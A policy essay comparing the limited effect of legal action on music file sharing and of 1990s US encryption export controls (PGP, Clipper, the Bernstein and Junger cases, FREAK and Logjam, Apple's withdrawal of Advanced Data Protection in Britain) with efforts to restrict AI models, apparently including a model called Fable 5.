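In *Impact of Legal Threats on Online Music Sharing Activity*, Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues (2006) tracked the files that more than 2,000 people were sharing, so their results did not depend on people reporting honestly. Those who shared the most cut back sharply after the legal threats, but a great deal of music remained available. Such lawsuits can have only a limited effect because a song stays available to everyone as long as a few people keep sharing it.

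France tried warnings instead. Under a 2009 law, known as HADOPI after the agency that enforced it, file sharers received two warnings before they faced a penalty. *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014) compared iTunes sales in France with those in other European countries and estimated that the law raised song sales by 22.5% and album sales by 25%. *Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates* (Arnold, Darmon and colleagues, 2014) surveyed about 2,000 French internet users and found no deterrent effect. Both findings could be partly right, since some people may have started buying music while others moved to forms of piracy that the agency didn't monitor.

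The evidence on blocking websites is more consistent. *Baywatch* (Poort, Leenheer and colleagues, 2014) found no lasting fall in the number of people downloading illegally after Dutch internet providers had to block the Pirate Bay. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (2020), by a team that again included Danaher and Smith, found a similar result in Britain, where blocking the Pirate Bay alone in 2012 sent its users to other pirate sites. But when providers blocked 53 sites in 2014, the affected users pirated less and used paid legal services 7% to 12% more. The team's research centre has received money from the film industry, though its finding that the 2012 block failed did not favour the industry. A plausible explanation for the different results is that users can easily replace one blocked site, but blocking dozens makes piracy enough trouble that a subscription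 seems worth the price.

Experts have disagreed since the Napster case about how many sales the record companies lost to file sharing. The record companies' experts reported lost CD sales among students, while Napster's expert argued that file sharing stimulated more sales than it displaced. The trial judge declined to rely on the Napster expert's report because the expert had done little to supervise the survey behind it. *The Effect of File Sharing on Record Sales* (Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf, 2007) compared download records from OpenNap servers with album sales and found an effect indistinguishable from zero. *Piracy on the High C's* (Rob and Waldfogel, 2006) surveyed college students and estimated that the industry lost about one sale for every five albums they downloaded. Most later studies also found some loss, but far less than one sale per download.

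### Back to central servers

Apple opened the iTunes store in April 2003 and sold songs for 99 cents each. It competed with free programs that could be unpleasant to use. The Austin Chronicle's reviewer complained of spyware in Kazaa and described a search for the Sir Douglas Quintet's "Mendocino" that found one copy, which took weeks of broken connections to download. Liang and colleagues also mention bogus files that outside interests had placed on the network. A dollar a song was a reasonable price for avoiding these problems, at least for someone who wanted only a few songs.

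Streaming was the better offer for people who wanted thousands of songs. Spotify opened in Europe in 2008 and in the United States in 2011, with a free version funded by advertising and a subscription without ads. Streaming put the music back on a company's servers and under its control. The company can see what each customer plays, close an account or remove a song for everybody. Nobody could have removed Neil Young's songs from the disks of Napster's users, but when he withdrew most of his recordings from Spotify in 2022, its subscribers could no longer play them there.

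The best evidence that availability affects piracy comes from television. NBC took its programmes off iTunes in December 2007 after a dispute with Apple. *Converting Pirates without Cannibalizing Purchasers* (Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues, 2010) estimated that piracy of those programmes rose by 11.4% as a result. The law and the risk of punishment had not changed, so the most likely reason is that people had lost a convenient way to pay. *As Streaming Reaches Flood Stage, Does It Stimulate or Depress Music Sales?* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2018) found that Spotify reduced music piracy, though it also replaced some paid downloads.

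According to the RIAA, US recorded-music revenue fell from $14.6 billion in 1999 to about $7 billion in the mid-2010s, even though the industry had won against Napster, Grokster and LimeWire and taken action against thousands of individuals. By 2023 revenue had recovered to $17.1 billion, 84% of it from streaming. Inflation makes the recovery look larger than it was, and piracy wasn't the only cause of the decline, since customers could now buy single songs instead of whole albums.

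Convenience and price therefore probably did more than prosecution to reduce music piracy. Enforcement still helped when it made piracy less convenient and people had a good legal alternative, as with the British blocks. In July 2001, Napster's users had hardly any legal alternative and could quickly download other free file-sharing programs.

### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

After the shutdown, Napster's users still had their songs and computers that could play them, so other programmers only had to provide a new way to find files. A new index would have been useless to Fable 5's users because, like other people who use a closed model on its developer's service, they had no copy to share. A leak of the weights would give people copies to share, as happened when LLaMA spread by BitTorrent.

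People who have already downloaded an open-weight model are much closer to Napster's users, because they could keep sharing the file over BitTorrent even if a court closed Hugging Face. The main difference is that an MP3 plays on any computer for almost nothing, while a very large model costs so much to run alone that most people would still use a host. Models also lose their appeal faster than songs do.

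## What did export controls on encryption software achieve?

Encryption software was easy to copy and cost little to use. In the 1990s, the United States tried to keep it from foreigners through export controls, the branch of law that Lutnick later used against Fable 5. People who were willing to look for strong encryption could still get it, but the controls kept it out of the browsers and office programs that most people abroad used. The controls also created weaknesses that were still causing security problems in 2015.

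### Why a home computer was enough

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. In older systems, the sender and recipient had to agree on a key in advance, which was awkward for strangers. Public-key encryption, which researchers published in the 1970s, gives each person a public key and a private key. Anyone can scramble a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient's private key will unscramble it.

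These calculations are slow, so a practical program uses them only to send a short, temporary key. It scrambles the message itself with a faster conventional method. The manual for PGP, the best-known program of this kind, describes this combination and lists versions for Unix and for MS-DOS, then the usual system on home computers. An ordinary PC could encrypt an email in seconds.

An eavesdropper without the key may have to try every possible one, and each extra bit in the key doubles the number of possibilities. Encrypting with a 128-bit key takes hardly more work than with a 40-bit key, but guessing it takes about 300 trillion trillion (2^88) times as much. A government that wanted to keep reading messages therefore had to stop people from getting strong encryption software or persuade them to use weak keys.

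### PGP leaves the country

Phil Zimmermann, a software engineer in Colorado, wrote the encryption program PGP (Pretty Good Privacy). He released it free in June 1991, partly because the Senate was considering a bill that called on communications companies to make sure the government could read messages. Copies soon appeared on Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups. By October 1993, according to *Testimony of Philip Zimmermann* (1993), the program had "spread organically" around the world. By then, volunteers in New Zealand and the Netherlands had helped write a new version and released it from abroad, so Americans were importing it.

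American law classed strong encryption with weapons and required a State Department licence to export it, as *Book Preview* explains. The Customs Service spent three years investigating whether Zimmermann had broken this law. Arthur wrote in The Independent that the maximum sentence was 51 months. In November 1994, customs officers stopped Zimmermann at an airport near Washington and questioned him without his lawyer.

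Zimmermann denied throughout the investigation that he had put PGP on the internet himself, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). On 11 January 1996, prosecutors told his lawyer that they would not charge him over the Usenet posting, in a letter that the lawyer published in *News Release* (Dubois, 1996). They gave no reason, and no court ever decided whether the posting was an illegal export. The investigation must have frightened other programmers, but it could not recall the copies of PGP that had already spread.

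Meanwhile, Zimmermann had found a legal way to export PGP, by printing its code in a book. The State Department had already allowed the export of another book of encryption code while refusing permission for a disk containing the same code. In 1995, MIT Press published all of PGP's source code, the text that programmers write and a computer turns into a working program. In his *Author's preface to the book* (1995), Zimmermann told readers that the reason for printing so much dull code had to do with their civil liberties.

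The Commerce Department kept this distinction when it took over the rules in 1996. Its regulations exempted printed source code but controlled the same text in electronic form. In 1997, Zimmermann's company exported a later version of PGP as more than 6,000 printed pages. Volunteers in Europe spent over 1,000 hours scanning and correcting the pages, then published the program online.

### A chip with a spare key

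In April 1993, the White House proposed a different way to preserve access. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had designed the Clipper chip to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had a built-in key, and two government agencies would each keep half of a copy. At the start of a call, the chip sent an encrypted copy of that call's key. Police with legal authority to listen could get both halves of the chip's key, use them to recover the call's key, and decrypt the conversation.

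Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed in 1994 that a user could defeat this system. The receiving chip tested the block of data with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could try random blocks until one passed the test but contained no usable key. Blaze estimated that this would take about 42 minutes on average.

The chip would probably have failed even without this flaw. The government kept the encryption method secret, so outsiders couldn't check whether it was sound. Foreign buyers had little reason to want a telephone whose keys were held by the US government. Its use was voluntary, and anyone who distrusted it could encrypt with PGP or other software instead. Few people outside the government bought Clipper telephones.

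Officials then sought similar access to software by promoting key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of each user's key for the authorities. Litt (1997), in *Summary of Testimony of Robert S. Litt*, gave the Justice Department's view that the spread of unbreakable encryption without such access was "a serious threat to public safety". Berman (1996), writing for the Center for Democracy and Technology in *How Current U.S. Encryption Policy Fails*, argued that the internet was global and unlike the telephone system, and that users should control their own security. Congress never made escrow compulsory.

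### How the rules loosened

The case for export controls was that they protected foreign intelligence gathering. *1997 Congressional Hearings* (1997) describes the aim as keeping foreign countries from encoding information in ways that would be hard to read. From 1992, companies could get quick approval to export software with keys of up to 40 bits. Exporting anything stronger usually required a slow application, which might fail.

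American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors. Zimmermann, by then the chairman of a company selling PGP, testified in favor of a bill to relax the controls (*Testimony of Philip R. Zimmermann*, 1996), but Congress did not pass it. President Bill Clinton could change the rules without Congress, and in November 1996 he moved commercial encryption from the State Department's weapons list to the Commerce Department's control. Companies could then export products with 56-bit keys for two years if they promised to develop products that gave the authorities a way to recover keys.

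In January 2000, the Commerce Department lifted most of its controls on encryption exports. Companies could sell retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review, and anyone could publish encryption source code on the internet if they notified the government. Some obligations remained, as did the ban on exports to embargoed countries.

### Is source code speech?

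Two academics had meanwhile challenged the controls in court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle as a paper and as source code. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. In April 1996, Judge Patel ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment. In December she held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning that they let officials forbid speech before publication. She reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department's rules in 1997.

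A Ninth Circuit panel upheld her decision two to one in May 1999. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion and gave applicants no prompt way to have a court review a refusal. But the judges limited their ruling to source code and declined to say that all software is speech.

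The panel's ruling lasted less than five months. In September 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. Commerce then relaxed its rules, and the case returned to the trial court, which dismissed it in 2003 because the government was not making any concrete threat against Bernstein. The withdrawn opinion is not binding precedent, although people often cite *Bernstein* as having established that code is speech.

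The other case went further. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on a website for his course on computers and the law. A trial judge ruled against him in 1998 because he considered source code more a functional device than a form of expression. In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit reversed the decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

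The Sixth Circuit added that the government may still regulate code for what it does, if the rule serves an important interest and restricts no more speech than it has to. The court did not decide whether the export controls met that test, and sent the case back so that the trial court could consider the relaxed rules of January 2000.

### Who got strong encryption, and who didn't

The controls failed to keep strong encryption out of foreigners' hands. In June 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Anyone with an internet connection could also download PGP for free.

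Most people never looked for strong encryption. They used whatever encryption came with their software, and American companies made much of that software. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, offered a 128-bit version to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. The export version created a 128-bit key but sent 88 of its bits unencrypted, so an eavesdropper had to guess only 40.

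In August 1995, Damien Doligez, a French student, broke one of these keys in eight days using about 120 ordinary workstations and a few larger machines. The table shows how long the same equipment would have taken to break longer keys.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time at Doligez's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 8 days |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | about 1,400 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 7 × 10²⁴ years |

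The figure for 56 bits overstates how secure those keys were. In 1998, the EFF broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000. Speedups of that kind are far from enough to break a 128-bit key.

Other mass-market products had similar weaknesses. The international edition of Lotus Notes, a widely used office program, had 64-bit keys, but it sent 24 of the bits in a form that only the NSA could decrypt. That left the NSA with 40 bits to guess, while everyone else had to guess all 64. Fortify, a free Australian program, restored the export version of Netscape's browser to full strength, but only users who knew about the weakness had a reason to look for the program.

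Officials could reasonably call the export controls a partial success, since much of the world's everyday traffic had weak encryption or none for most of the 1990s. But the controls also did harm, because a key that a student could guess in 1995 gave bank customers and companies little protection from criminals or other governments. We can't weigh the benefit against this harm because how much intelligence the United States gained is secret.

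The weak keys also outlasted the rules. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two first agree on an encryption method. Many websites continued to accept export-grade methods long after 2000 in case an old browser needed them. In March 2015, researchers announced an attack called FREAK, which worked as follows:

1. An attacker on the same network, such as a café's wifi, altered the browser's opening message so that it asked for export-grade encryption.
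2. The website replied with a 512-bit public key, the longest the old rules had allowed for this purpose. Public keys have to be much longer than conventional ones to be equally secure, so 512 bits was weak.
3. Because of a bug, many browsers accepted the weak key although they had not asked for it.
4. The attacker worked out the matching private key, which took several hours and about $100 of rented computing, and could then read or alter the traffic.

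At first, more than a third of secure websites were vulnerable. Two months later, researchers announced Logjam, a similar attack on another way of agreeing keys. It exploited a flaw in the protocol itself, so it didn't need a bug in the browser. Roughly 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable to it. Most of these used the same 512-bit number in their calculations, so after about a week of preparation an attacker could break individual connections in around a minute. By then, the companies that had weakened their products to satisfy the export rules had been free to sell strong ones for 15 years.

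### When Apple turned encryption off

PGP was free but hard to use. In 1999, Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave 12 people 90 minutes to sign and encrypt an email with it. Only four succeeded, and three sent the secret message unencrypted by mistake. Large services later removed this difficulty. In 2016, WhatsApp finished turning on end-to-end encryption for more than a billion people, so that only the sender's and recipient's devices held the keys. Users didn't have to do anything, but they came to depend on the company to leave encryption on.

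Apple offers end-to-end encryption for most iCloud data as an optional setting, Advanced Data Protection (ADP). Without it, Apple holds the keys to iCloud backups, photos and many other files, and can unlock them under a lawful order. With ADP on, only the user's devices have the keys, so Apple cannot read that data even when ordered to, as The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* explains.

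In February 2025, Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection (ADP) in the United Kingdom after it received a technical capability notice, an order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 that requires a company to remain able to give data to the authorities. A company may not reveal that it has received such a notice (Privacy International, *PI Apple TCN Challenge*). The details are still secret, but Martin (2026) concludes in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that Apple appears to have complied by withdrawing ADP.

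Apple lists ten kinds of data that new British users can no longer protect with Advanced Data Protection (ADP), including backups, photos, notes and voice memos. Another 15 kinds, such as passwords and health records, remain end-to-end encrypted by default, as do iMessage and FaceTime. But an iCloud backup without ADP includes the key to the user's stored messages, so the loss of protection extends to those messages too.

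Apple also says that it cannot turn ADP off for people who already use it. It can only tell them to turn it off themselves by a deadline if they want to keep their iCloud accounts. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), Apple had not set a deadline by 19 November 2026, 21 months after the withdrawal.

The civil liberties group Liberty (2026), which is challenging the British government's power to issue these notices, cites an estimate of 39 to 40 million iCloud users in the United Kingdom. Probably far fewer had turned on ADP, because users have to find the setting and can lose their data if they lose their devices and recovery key. The notice took the option away from all UK users but changed the protection only of those who would have used ADP.

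Britain's original notice may have covered iCloud customers anywhere in the world, according to a court filing described in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*. The American government objected, and in August 2025 its Director of National Intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The Financial Times reported a new notice that September, apparently limited to British users. Apple still offers ADP everywhere except Britain.

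The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the British court that hears such cases, dismissed Apple's first challenge because circumstances had changed. Apple began a second in July 2026. On 19 November, the tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), rejected the government's claim that merely confirming Apple had received a notice would endanger national security. They have not ruled on whether the notice is lawful. Both sides are aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

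The government argues that a judge can authorise a search of a suspect's home or car, and that online data should be no different. A spokesperson told Martin that Apple had helped the police for years and that the notice only required it to remain able to do so. That description is fair for data to which Apple holds the keys, but not for data protected by ADP, which was designed to prevent Apple from accessing it.

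A British user can still encrypt files with a free program such as VeraCrypt or GnuPG (a counterpart of PGP) before storing them in iCloud. Apple then can't read the files, so a notice to Apple doesn't help the police read them. The police have to break into the user's device or demand the password. Under British law, refusing can lead to two years in prison, or five in cases involving national security or child abuse.

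Many suspects won't take this trouble. In 2018, technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued that criminals would not simply change services once they knew the authorities had access to one. Few people ever used PGP, which suggests the officials were right about most criminals. The argument is weaker for someone planning a serious crime, who has more reason than most people to learn how the free programs work.

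### The same law, applied to a copy and to a service

The Commerce Department used the same regulations against PGP's successors and Fable 5. Under the 1996 rules, posting encryption software on a website that foreigners could reach counted as an export unless the owner took steps to keep them out. A foreigner who downloaded the program needed nothing more from the sender, whereas a user of Fable 5 still depended on its provider. That is why investigators could do nothing about the copies of PGP in three years, while one letter was enough to withdraw Fable 5.

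An open-weight model is more like PGP. China's draft rules would let publishers release new open-weight models once they have told the government, much as the United States has done with encryption source code since 2000.

The free speech argument is harder to apply to model weights, and the encryption cases don't settle whether it does apply. Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish text that other programmers could read. A file of weights contains billions of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader, so a government could argue that publishing it is closer to shipping a machine than to describing one. A developer could reply that researchers study weights and learn from them, and that the Sixth Circuit protected source code even though it can also be made to run.

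In both periods, export controls worked best on established companies. Netscape and Lotus weakened their products and Anthropic withdrew its model, while hobbyists passed PGP around despite the law. A Netscape user abroad could at least repair the browser, because it ran on the user's own computer. British iCloud users can't turn ADP back on, but they can replace it with equally strong free software that runs on the computers they already have. Fable 5's users had no such substitute.
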